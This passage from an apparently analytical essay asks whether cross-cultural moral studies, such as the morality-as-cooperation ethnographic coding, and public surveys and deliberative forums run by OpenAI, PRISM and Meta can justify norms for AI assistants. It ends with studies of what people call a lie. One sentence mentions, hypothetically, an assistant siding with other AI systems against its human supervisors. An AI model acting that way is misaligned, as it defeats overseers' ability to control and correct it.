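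Curry and his coauthors, all at Oxford, start from a distinction in game theory. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two people fight over a fish. In a non-zero-sum game both can gain, as when neither could land the fish alone. Humans have met the same few problems of cooperation again and again, and the authors think that morality is the collection of instincts, customs and institutions that solve them. They call this theory morality-as-cooperation, and they derive seven rules from it:

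- **Help your family.** Relatives share genes, so a gene for helping them can spread even if helping is costly. In the biologist W. D. Hamilton's formula, it spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the brother has to gain more than twice what the helper loses.
- **Help your group.** Some tasks succeed only if people coordinate, and it often matters less what they all do than that they all do the same. Conventions, badges of membership and loyalty make this easier.
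- **Return favors.** In a prisoner's dilemma each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. People who will meet again can escape the trap by cooperating only with those who cooperate. Gratitude, repayment and revenge all serve this purpose.
- **Be brave.** Rivals can avoid a damaging fight if each displays how strong and determined they are.
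- **Defer to superiors.** Such displays settle the matter only if the weaker side then gives way.
- **Divide disputed resources fairly.** When two bargainers are equally powerful, equal shares are the natural settlement.
- **Respect other people's property.** Letting whoever had a thing first keep it also prevents a fight.

The authors predict that people in every culture will regard these seven behaviors as morally good, with one kind of exception. People may condemn cooperation that comes at the expense of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. The exception is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can nearly always explain a counterexample by pointing to some larger cooperation.

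### From an old ethnography to a number

The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies, or anthropologists' descriptions of how a people lives. Curry and colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, including the Maasai, the Highland Scots, the Iroquois and the Trobriand Islanders. For each society, the archive had to hold at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, some of it by a trained ethnographer who had stayed for over a year and knew the language. Neighboring peoples borrow each other's customs, so ten neighbors with the same rule may amount to only one independent case. Sampling from around the world reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

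Indexers had already labeled the archive's paragraphs by subject. The researchers took the paragraphs under "Ethics" and "Norms" and added others found by keyword. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704 and the newest from 2009.

A coder checked each paragraph for evidence that people considered each of seven behaviors good or bad, and entered 1 for good and −1 for bad. Words such as "duty" and "virtue" counted as approval, and so did condemnation of the opposite behavior.

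One ethnography of the Amhara of Ethiopia reports that "flouting kinship obligation is regarded as a shameful deviation, indicating an evil character". Because this sentence condemns people who fail to help relatives, it scores a 1 for the family rule, even though it does not praise those who do help. It scores nothing for bravery or property, which it does not address. That single 1 is enough to record the family rule as present among the Amhara. The sentence does not specify which relatives count, how much they may ask for, or what an Amhara judge should do when a cousin is on trial.

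Curry and Mullins coded all the paragraphs and picked out 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded those independently. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property and only 0.14 for fairness. The third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fairness, whereas Curry and Mullins wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The three then discussed their differences until none remained, so the final figures depend heavily on Curry and Mullins's definitions, at least for fairness.

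### One exception in 962 judgments

The coders identified 962 moral judgments, and 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom "to steal openly from others is admirable in that it shows a person's dominance". Curry and colleagues interpret this as respect for toughness outweighing respect for property, and they note that seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk support respect for property. They are probably right, though their theory lets them explain away exactly this kind of exception.

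The coders found the property rule in 54 of the 60 societies and the fairness rule in only 9. The average society had 4.4 of the seven rules, and the Somali and the Khasi of India each had just one. So none of the seven strictly passes the attested test.

The authors attribute the missing rules to gaps in the record, since ethnographers did not set out to answer their question. They found that societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have more of the rules (a correlation of 0.43). This explanation is believable for property, which is missing from six societies, but weaker for fairness, which is missing from 51.

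They also found no significant difference between regions in how often the rules appeared. With only about ten societies per region, they could easily have missed a modest difference. But if these rules were found only in the West, the pattern would have been obvious.

In the University of Oxford's *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, Curry says, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The data show only that when ethnographers recorded a moral judgment about one of these behaviors, it was almost always approval. This is still strong evidence against Locke and the more extreme forms of descriptive relativism, but not against moral relativism.

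### A machine reads 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to the rest of the archive by counting words. They listed words and phrases for each rule, such as "clan" for family, "fealty" for deference and "split the difference" for fairness, and made similar lists for the corresponding vices. The three researchers and five colleagues suggested the first entries. A database of related words supplied many more, and the researchers then removed the mistakes. A program calculated what share of the words came from each list in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60.

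The researchers converted these shares into a yes or no using a statistical model fitted to 2,436 paragraphs that humans had already coded. The table compares the human results with the model's.

| Rule | Favorable judgments found by hand | Societies with the rule, by hand (of 60) | Same 60 societies, by machine | All 256 societies, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 214 | 47 (78%) | 88% | 80% |
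| Group | 127 | 44 (73%) | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 43 (72%) | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 101 | 32 (53%) | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 133 | 35 (58%) | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 17 | 9 (15%) | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 218 | 54 (90%) | 85% | 78% |

The model matched the human coders on about 80 percent of paragraphs. Humans had found the family rule in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs, so a program that always answered "absent" would have matched them 94 percent of the time. The model flagged 110 of the 138 but also 469 others, so about four in five of its detections were false. False detections help explain why the model's figures for the original 60 societies are nearly all higher than the human ones. The figures for bravery also differ because the 2024 list included generosity.

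Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate. They argue that moral words are about as common in the paragraphs on the 196 new societies as in those on the original 60, so the model probably exaggerates by a similar amount in both, and the true rates are probably similar too. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and hand-coding even a few dozen of the new societies would be a better test. Counting words also cannot show whether a people thinks helping one's family is good or bad, so the machine reading covers many more societies without testing whether any of them disapproves of the seven behaviors.

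The researchers also read some of the passages themselves and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and treat great healers as their heroes. Another reported that the Navajo give help freely and recognize no moral duty to return it, though a different ethnographer had described them as keeping a careful balance of debts. Pashtun adults in Swat, Pakistan, encourage children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues think these cases show competition between the seven values rather than outright rejection of any. This explanation fits the Pashtun, who admire a thief's daring, but it fits the !Kung less well because the report does not describe them as giving up bravery in battle for another of the seven values.

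### Could the method have found disapproval?

The search by Curry and colleagues could have turned up condemnation of the seven behaviors as well as approval. A search that could only find approval would prove nothing. Their search terms, listed in an online supplement, include "immoral", "blame" and "vice". The search for family duties also includes "nepotism", a word people use when they disapprove of helping relatives.

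The instructions to coders are easier to fault. Coders were told to count any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, even if the ethnographer was only using a convenient label, and they had no such shortcut for disapproval. The definitions also excluded counterexamples to some rules. The coding guide describes the property rule as not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues quote a book on the Bedouin that calls taking an enemy's cattle "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". A raider who did this would not have broken the rule as the guide defines it.

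In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count against the theory. He mentioned utilitarians who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and anarchist communities that reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such views and found none in their sample, and concluded that these people must be outliers. But an ethnographer who sums up the ethics of the Bemba or the Hopi describes the prevailing view, and might leave out a minority that rejected it. Such a summary would have included the views of Puntambekar's "caste men" but not Puntambekar's own. Alfano and colleagues admit that the archive cannot show how moral views differ between men and women, old and young, or rich and poor.

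The archive also consists mostly of outsiders describing other people's morals in English. Harvey Whitehouse, a co-author of the 2019 study, points out in the University of Oxford's announcement that the ethnographers wrote their descriptions before the theory existed and independently of it. They can't have slanted the evidence to suit Curry, but they could still have shared assumptions about what morality is. The Kapauku of New Guinea have an idea of justice called *uta-uta*, "half-half", which their ethnographer thought came very close to "what we call equity". A coder working from his English description has to rely on his judgement. Buitron and Walker (2023), in *Cognitive science*, argue that researchers should use ethnography to redefine their concepts as well as to help design experiments. On that view, a careful study of *uta-uta* might change what counts as fairness, whereas Curry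 and colleagues fixed their seven categories before coding began.

### What the seven rules leave out

Bloom also complained that the theory leaves out large parts of morality. He suggested that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and would object if a stranger punched someone in the face. Curry and colleagues replied that hitting is not wrong in itself. People, they argued, condemn unprovoked battery because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment and self-defense because these support cooperation, and are neutral about some harm between competitors.

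They suggested that many rules about sex solve problems of cooperation between partners, parents and rivals. They gave a similar answer to the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who had cited the Indian taboo on killing cows as a moral rule unrelated to cooperation. The authors replied that people may see the cow as family, as a symbol of their group, or as a benefactor who deserves gratitude. Any of these might be true, but a theory that can explain the same taboo in three ways needs evidence for one explanation over the others.

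Smith and Kurzban also objected that moral rules are often selfish or destructive. The authors agreed that they can be, and said we should expect this of strategies that evolved because they benefited those who followed them. This reply defends the theory well.

The philosopher David Wong raised the problem of moral rules that conflict. According to the *Analects*, Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and condemned theft, so a researcher coding their teachings for moral values would code them the same way. Wong doubts that every such conflict has a single correct answer.

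Curry and colleagues concede that they could record only whether a rule was present, not how strongly people held it or what it outweighed. They found 18 further passages in which two of the rules conflicted, nine of them involving family and group. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, and that revenge was an overwhelming duty in some places but gave way to group harmony in others. They say the theory predicts such variation because societies face different problems of cooperation. Curry told Quartz, in *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, that people around the world differ hugely in their priorities. People mostly need moral guidance when two good rules conflict, and the evidence for a common code does not extend to those cases.

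### How agreement shrinks as a rule becomes specific

The coding guide for reciprocity includes both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologize. If one village requires a murdered man's brother to kill the murderer and another requires him to accept the murderer's apology, both villages count as evidence for the same universal rule.

Curry and colleagues cite earlier studies of narrower questions, which found less agreement. Taking revenge was a prescribed norm in 48 of 80 societies (60 percent). Vengeance by a whole group of kin was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies (54 percent) and a moral duty in only 38 (23 percent). These studies used different samples, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But we should expect narrower rules to be less common, because a rule that can be satisfied in several ways must appear in at least as many societies as any one of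 those ways.

Property is a starker case. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and their examples of property include people. A kingdom where chiefs own slaves and a village that forbids slavery can both approve of "respect other people's property". The researchers acknowledge that if they had coded for narrower rules about ownership, each would have turned up less often.

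People who share a culture can still disagree about a specific rule. In an experiment described by Smith and Kurzban, one player did three times as much work as another, and the two then judged how to divide their earnings. The player who had worked more thought dividing the money in proportion to work was fairer, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Both believed in fairness, and either answer would have fit the guide for the 60 societies.

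People can agree on a broadly worded rule because it leaves the hard choices to whoever applies it, which for an assistant is mostly the developer. If everyone accepted the rule "Be fair", a company could adopt it, train its model to prefer proportional shares to equal ones, and truthfully call its principle universal. The company's values would still reach users, through training that few of them ever see. To test the export claim properly, we have to examine norms in the detail an assistant needs to act on them.

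### Why a human rule may not suit an assistant

Even a specific rule that every society accepted might be wrong for an assistant, which is nobody's relative, comrade, rival or neighbor.

For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent to helping kin might be favoring its developer's employees or products, which most users would consider corrupt. Loyalty to one's group is also troubling, because it is unclear what an assistant's group would be. An assistant that sided with its developer's country would be useless to much of the world, and one that sided with other AI systems against the people supervising them would be dangerous.

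Reciprocity applies to AI assistants in part. An assistant should do what it has agreed to do and make amends for its mistakes. But it shouldn't work harder for users who thank it, and it certainly shouldn't take revenge on users who insult it. Bravery hardly applies to a program with no body to risk. An assistant that was always ready to take on challenges might exceed its instructions, and the user would bear the risk.

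Deference looks more promising because assistants follow instructions, but people in many of the 60 societies owe deference to elders and chiefs, while the Model Spec ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, the business deploying the model or the user. As users, a grandfather and his teenage grandson have the same authority over the assistant. Too much deference also conflicts with honesty, for example when a user is wrong but wants the assistant to agree.

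The remaining two rules fit better. For an assistant, respect for property means not helping anyone steal, and not deleting a user's files or spending their money without permission. But an assistant would need a stricter rule than the one in the coding guide, since it should not help one group rob another. Fairness means treating users evenhandedly, but the coders found this rule least often. They found far more evidence of favoring one's own family and group than of impartiality.

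Some of the most important norms for AI assistants are missing from the list. Curry and colleagues did not test honesty, so their study provides no direct evidence about truthfulness, the value that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents requested most. They name honesty among the moral phenomena that their theory has yet to explain, and the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* still lists honesty, sympathy and liberty as open questions, along with whether there might be more to morality than cooperation. The study also did not test a general rule against harming people. In 1906, Edvard Westermarck counted approval of honesty and prohibitions of homicide as universal, but he surveyed mankind at large, without a fixed sample of societies.

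Human societies give special rules to people in special roles, so assistants should not be given all seven rules automatically, and norms for assistants should not be dismissed because they aren't among the seven. A judge who loves her son may still have to step aside when he is on trial, and an interpreter who admires courage should still translate a coward's words accurately. People can accept these restrictions without caring any less about family or courage, because they understand what judges and interpreters are for. Whether they would accept a restriction on an assistant likewise depends on what they think an assistant is for.

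The seven rules do help a developer understand users. Someone who asks whether to send half their wages to a brother is probably acting on a duty that most of the societies in the sample recognized. An assistant that treated the payment as a budgeting error would misunderstand the question.

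## Asking people in many countries how an assistant should behave

Researchers and companies have tried several ways of asking people what an assistant is for and what it may do. OpenAI has asked people to rank ready-made answers, two researchers at Oxford have analyzed rules that people wrote in their own words, and Meta has had people debate proposals for a weekend before rating them. All three methods are relevant to the endorsed test.

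### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

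OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings from this "Model Spec Ranker" matched those of participants about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty and humility (for example, expressing uncertainty), fairness, and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

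It is hard to say how good 80 percent is. Four answers make six pairs, and a random ranking would agree with a participant's on about three of them. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, the ranker did much better than chance but still disagreed with participants on about one pair in five. It would help to know how often participants agreed with one another, but OpenAI left disagreement among them for future research. If two participants typically agreed on 80 percent of pairs, the Model Spec fits the group about as well as any one participant's opinions do, whereas if they agreed on 95 percent, it fits much worse.

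An average also cannot show that a norm passes the endorsed test, which requires a majority in each population. Most Kenyan participants could have disliked an answer that the group as a whole preferred. There were also too few Kenyans to tell whether other Kenyans felt the same way, as the exercise averaged fewer than 40 participants per country outside the United States.

The result also depends on which model does the ranking, because, as OpenAI points out, a rule such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can be read in several ways. The ranker was also trained on data about human preferences, so it might have ranked answers much as people do even without the Model Spec. In that case, the 80 percent partly measures how well a model trained on people's preferences predicts them. Running the same model with no rulebook, or with a rival company's, would show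 how much of the agreement comes from OpenAI's rules.

The prompts probably lowered the figure, since people disagree less about how to answer a request for a recipe than about these prompts. Requiring everyone to read English may have raised it, because a Kenyan who reads English well enough to compare four long answers has probably had more schooling and more contact with American media than many other Kenyans.

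### Who decided what to change

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the rankings and explanations and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed some points the model missed, for example that participants would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

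OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. They weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as the possibility that a permissive rule could allow mass political manipulation. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without having to think about children's safety or users' emotional dependence.

These are good reasons not to treat a ranking as a vote. But they apply mostly to politics and sex, so OpenAI was freest to overrule participants on the topics where they disagreed with the Model Spec most. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

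The company says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input is to change it. The public therefore has the least influence over the fixed limits. This is reasonable for a ban on helping to build bombs, because a poll of 1,000 people is not a good enough reason to lift it. It is harder to defend for any fixed limit based more on taste than on danger.

### Rules in people's own words

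Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took their 1,500 answers from PRISM, a dataset that combines a survey with conversations between the same people and various language models. Participants were asked to imagine instructing an AI how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should always have and the behavior they did not want. Answers averaged 40 words. Participants saw no list of values, so their answers show what they thought of unprompted.

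The researchers sorted the answers using a list of about fifty values and marked each mention as favorable, mixed or unfavorable. Truthfulness came first at 49 percent, followed by friendliness and care (23 percent), usefulness and politeness (22 percent each), and keeping people safe (21 percent).

Most of the 49 percent who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual", "correct" or "accurate". Honesty was a separate category, and only 9 percent asked for it. The 49 percent is therefore mainly evidence that people want correct information. It is weaker evidence of how they feel about lying, since an assistant can be wrong without deceiving anyone.

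The answers about safety show how support for a value can shrink when it becomes a rule. Of the 329 people who mentioned keeping others safe from danger, 319 were in favor, 10 had mixed feelings and none were against. Support was lower for guardrails, the refusals and warnings that developers use to keep users safe. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 65 percent wanted them, 11 percent had mixed feelings and 23 percent rejected them, often as censorship. One respondent had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and resented the model's refusal to play the parent. Many of those with mixed feelings wanted a warning they could override, which would turn a fixed limit into a default.

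Respondents also disagreed about what counts as neutral. Eighteen percent did not want an assistant to push opinions on them, but some of them complained that assistants pushed a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others a "woke/liberal" one. Both groups could support a rule requiring neutrality and then object to the same answer for opposite reasons. Of the 15 percent of respondents who mentioned human-like behavior, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent did not.

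Some respondents distinguished between defaults and fixed limits on their own. For instance, they wanted an assistant to avoid aggressive language unless the user asked for it, but they also listed things it should never do. People can't express this distinction if they are only asked to rank answers.

The rough order of the values is fairly reliable, but another coder might have produced quite different percentages. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.49, somewhat below the 0.58 that Curry and colleagues reported for their ethnographies. A language model coding the same answers agreed slightly better with the first coder, at 0.55. The model found more values per answer than the human did, but nine of its ten most common values were the same.

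Some answers also differed by region. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty and considering several views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and offer these results only as leads for further research.

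The sample is less global than the figure of 75 countries suggests. PRISM includes samples of the British and American public that match the census. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale concede that its coverage of the global South is limited to one African country, two South American countries and one unidentified Asian country. Their finding that sub-Saharan Africans were less likely to ask for a diversity of viewpoints is therefore based on data from only one country.

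### Debating before deciding

Most people have never had to decide whether a chatbot should draw on local newspapers or international bodies, so their first answer may not be very informative. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling for questions of this kind. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the method's aim as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think with more time and information. Organizers survey participants, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again.

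Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum of this kind on chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the opinions of 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Over a weekend, they discussed 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions. The table shows the percentage in favor of each of nine proposals after the discussions.

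| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Use past conversations even if the user does not know | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Draw on the user's national organizations, unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalize a group | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |
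| Draw on the user's national organizations, whatever their human rights record | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| Draw perspectives from the country that created the chatbot | 77 | 51 | 48 | 58 |
| Use the user's online activity to personalize answers | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| Let users interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 |

The four countries agreed on the first six proposals, each of which had majority support in all four or in none. The two about national organizations are especially relevant to the export claim. People wanted chatbots to reflect local views, but not to repeat them regardless of content. They set the limit at human rights, which Gabriel suggests as a possible basis for an overlapping consensus. But people who agree on the phrase "human rights" may apply it differently, as in An-Na'im's example of amputation.

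In Brazil, 77 percent supported the proposal about the chatbot's country of origin, far more than in any other country, though a critic of exported values would expect Brazilians to reject it. Sixty-two percent of Brazilians also wanted chatbots to cite local media and national organizations even when these contradicted the maker's values, so at least 39 percent must have supported both ideas. They may have wanted to hear from both the maker's country and their own, or they may not have thought of the maker's country as a source of bias. Either way, the result does not suggest much resentment of foreign chatbots in Brazil.

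The sharpest disagreement was over whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalize answers. Before the weekend of debate, 70 percent of Brazilians and 33 percent of Germans wanted this. Afterward 65 and 32 percent did, so the gap barely narrowed. When the proposal required the user's permission, however, a majority in every country supported it, from 58 percent in Germany to 83 percent in Brazil. A developer that makes such tracking optional can therefore satisfy most people in both countries. It still has to choose whether tracking is on or off by default, and Brazilians and Germans might disagree about that.

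### How much the debate changed

Chang and colleagues compared the shift in participants' opinions with the shift in the control group, for 36 ratings in each of the four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed statistically significant differences, where chance alone would produce about seven. The discussions clearly changed some opinions but left most roughly unchanged. The largest effect was on support for an assistant using past conversations without the user's knowledge. In Brazil, this support fell by over a point more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10.

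Participants in the four countries deliberated separately, each group in its own language. Brazilians never heard Germans explain why tracking worried them, so the forum cannot show whether talking to each other would have brought their views closer. It also did not test Taylor's idea that lasting agreement requires mutual understanding.

Chang and colleagues are too confident that their results generalize to the whole population of each country. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels. About a third expressed interest, and fewer than one in ten took part. Weighting corrected the sample for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but could not correct for the curiosity that made people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release.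 Those who had not were generally more cautious, so a sample with fewer enthusiasts might have favored stricter rules.

### Later forums in Asia, Africa and the Middle East

Meta repeated the exercise in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 887 participants according to its *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. This time the subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, participants preferred to choose for themselves what an agent remembers about them, and they were uncomfortable with agents that completed tasks without keeping them informed. A year earlier, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States had shown much the same concern for being informed and in control,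 which makes this the best-supported finding of the forums.

The countries still differed in how much they would leave to an AI agent. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* analyzes what appears to be the same deliberation in Nigeria and South Africa. In Nigeria, 83 percent approved of agents remembering users' past behavior by default, compared with 58 percent in South Africa. People in both countries strongly supported letting users choose what an agent remembers. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that support for this kind of control rose by 17.9 percent after deliberation, more than support for any other proposal.

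Tsoi attributes the gap between Nigeria and South Africa to culture, but two national averages cannot show that, because the participants might also have differed in age, income or experience with AI. A majority in both countries approved of the default, so the norm passes the endorsed test in both despite the 25-point gap.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants in 2024 also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region to standardized ones. A forum in November 2025 with 503 participants from India and the United States covered how agents should do this. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries wanted agents to ask users directly and not to infer their culture from their location or language. This seems to weaken the case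 for giving each country its own defaults. Asking users also avoids the problem that national defaults create for dissenters.

Meta's role is a reason for some caution, because a company that chooses a forum's questions can influence the results even when the answers are counted accurately. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 forum, and in 2024 it asked people *how* agents should provide personalized experiences, which left little room to say that they shouldn't. It then presented the results as public support for "a vision for personalized AI", a product it hopes to sell. Stanford ran the deliberations and outside experts vetted the briefing materials, so there is no reason to doubt the counts themselves.

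Five other companies, including Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere, joined Meta for the 2025 forum, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced that more would take part in 2026. Having several companies involved makes it harder for one of them to set the agenda in its own interest, though they may share an interest in selling agents.

### What the answers are worth as evidence

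Having people rank answers has an advantage over asking them about a principle, because they respond to an assistant's actual behavior. But they may reward qualities they would not endorse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who want the truth can choose a false answer because they do not recognize the error. OpenAI's participants could have done the same, so their rankings are better evidence about tone, or about whether an assistant should answer at all, than about accuracy.

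Answers to open-ended questions show what people care about before a researcher suggests anything. They are strong evidence that many people want accurate information, but weak evidence about values that few people mention. Only 2 percent of PRISM respondents asked for privacy, but large majorities in Meta's forum, where the organizers raised the subject, wanted control over their data. These results are compatible because people can care about something they may not think of in the few minutes they spend on a survey question.

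Deliberation gives the best evidence about trade-offs because participants hear the case against a proposal before they rate it. But they rate the proposal's wording without seeing the conduct it would lead to. A Spaniard who voted for chatbots to be "inoffensive by default" did not see which jokes, facts or criticisms of religion a company would remove to make them inoffensive. Researchers could better test whether people really endorse a rule by letting them debate it, showing them how an assistant behaves under it, and then asking again whether they support it.

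Assistants may also be shaping the opinions researchers collect. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals, including the chatbot proposals from Meta's 2023 forum, with six leading models. Of those who discussed the chatbot proposals, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the forum's American participants, which is reassuring if deliberation improves opinions. However, unlike the original deliberations, the conversations with models did not bring people's opinions closer together.

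This complicates the endorsed test. Suppose a survey in 2030 finds that most people everywhere approve of how assistants handle politics. Many of them will have spent years talking to assistants that handle politics that way, so their approval may be a result of exported values rather than evidence against the export claim. Surveys from 2023 to 2025 are less open to this objection because people had used assistants for less time, which is a reason to keep the older data.

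The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, runs a series of international surveys called the Global Dialogues. One round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and the organization says it should not be read as a nationally representative poll. Much of the series concerns trust more than conduct. The organization's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that 32 percent of people in Asia trust AI companies and that their trust in government is lower, while Europeans trust government more than AI companies. It adds that how much oversight people want for agents often depends on which kind of institution their society trusts. A rule that tells an assistant to defer to official sources may therefore seem like common sense in one country but propaganda in another.

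### Who was left out

All of these studies ran online, with people who had volunteered for surveys or paid tasks. They leave out anyone without an internet connection and, in practice, most people who have trouble reading. Meta offers participants in its forums help with technology, internet access and childcare, which makes taking part easier for people who have already agreed to come.

Language further limited who could take part. OpenAI and PRISM required English. The 2024 forum took place in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, so a Nigerian could not take part in Hausa or Yoruba. Meta's chatbot and agent forums together covered nine countries, but not China, Indonesia or Pakistan. A norm that won a majority in all nine would pass the endorsed test for those populations, but we would not know whether it would pass in a large part of the world.

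National samples of a few hundred people also include too few members of most minorities to show what those groups think. If 78 percent of Germans support a rule, the other 22 percent might be scattered across the population, or they might include most members of one religious community. The objection to the rule would be much more serious in the second case, but a sample of 402 is usually too small to distinguish the two.

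Finally, researchers mostly asked people to imagine themselves as users, although assistant norms also protect third parties. Chang and colleagues report one exception, in which participants considered whether someone may use a chatbot to conduct a relationship with another person who doesn't know AI is involved. Majorities in all four countries opposed this, from 52 percent in Brazil to 67 percent in Spain. Most of the other proposals concerned what a chatbot may do to its user, and few concerned what it may help the user do to others.

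## Not deceiving the user

Nearly half of PRISM's respondents asked for truthfulness, and OpenAI's participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec about honesty. But people who agree that an assistant should be honest may still disagree about what counts as a lie and which lies are wrong.

### What people call a lie

In a typical lie, the speaker says something false, does not believe it, and wants the listener to believe it. These features usually occur together, so it is hard to tell from ordinary conversation which of them matters. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay separated them by writing eight short stories, one for each combination of features present or absent, and asking Americans to rate how clearly the speaker in each had lied.

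*Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) summarizes studies of what makes people call a statement a lie. For Coleman and Kay's American participants, the speaker's disbelief in the statement mattered most, then the intention to deceive, while the statement's falsity hardly mattered. A replication in Saudi Arabia produced the same order. In Ecuador and Spain, falsity mattered more than intent, and in Japan and Indonesia it mattered most.

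*Lying* (Erut, 2021), a doctoral thesis in anthropology, reports the largest test of this kind. Erut and colleagues gave lightly adapted versions of the stories to 1,307 people in ten countries and eleven languages. The table shows which features each story was meant to have.

| Story | Statement is false | Speaker disbelieves it | Speaker means to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moe ate Juliet's cake and blames the dog | yes | yes | yes |
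| Lana says, correctly, that John ate the fries | no | no | no |
| Carl is going out for forbidden ice cream and says he is "going by the pharmacy", not knowing that it has moved | yes | no | yes |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have a fever | no | yes | yes |
| Sam thanks his hostess for a "terrific party" after a dismal evening | yes | yes | no |
| Johana hides a date with her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been sick | no | no | yes |
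| A nurse mixes up two charts and misidentifies a patient | yes | no | no |
| Jason calls in sick on the day of a big game, and really is ill | no | yes | no |

Participants rated how much they agreed that the speaker had lied. A statistical model estimated how much each feature raised their agreement, with zero meaning no effect. The estimates were 1.73 for intent, 1.44 for falsity and 1.16 for disbelief. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain, but all three features clearly matter. They mattered in every population except the Shipibo of Peru. Erut left the Shipibo out of the main analysis, partly because interviewers had translated the stories on the spot. Every other population rated Moe's story the clearest lie and Lana's the least like a lie.

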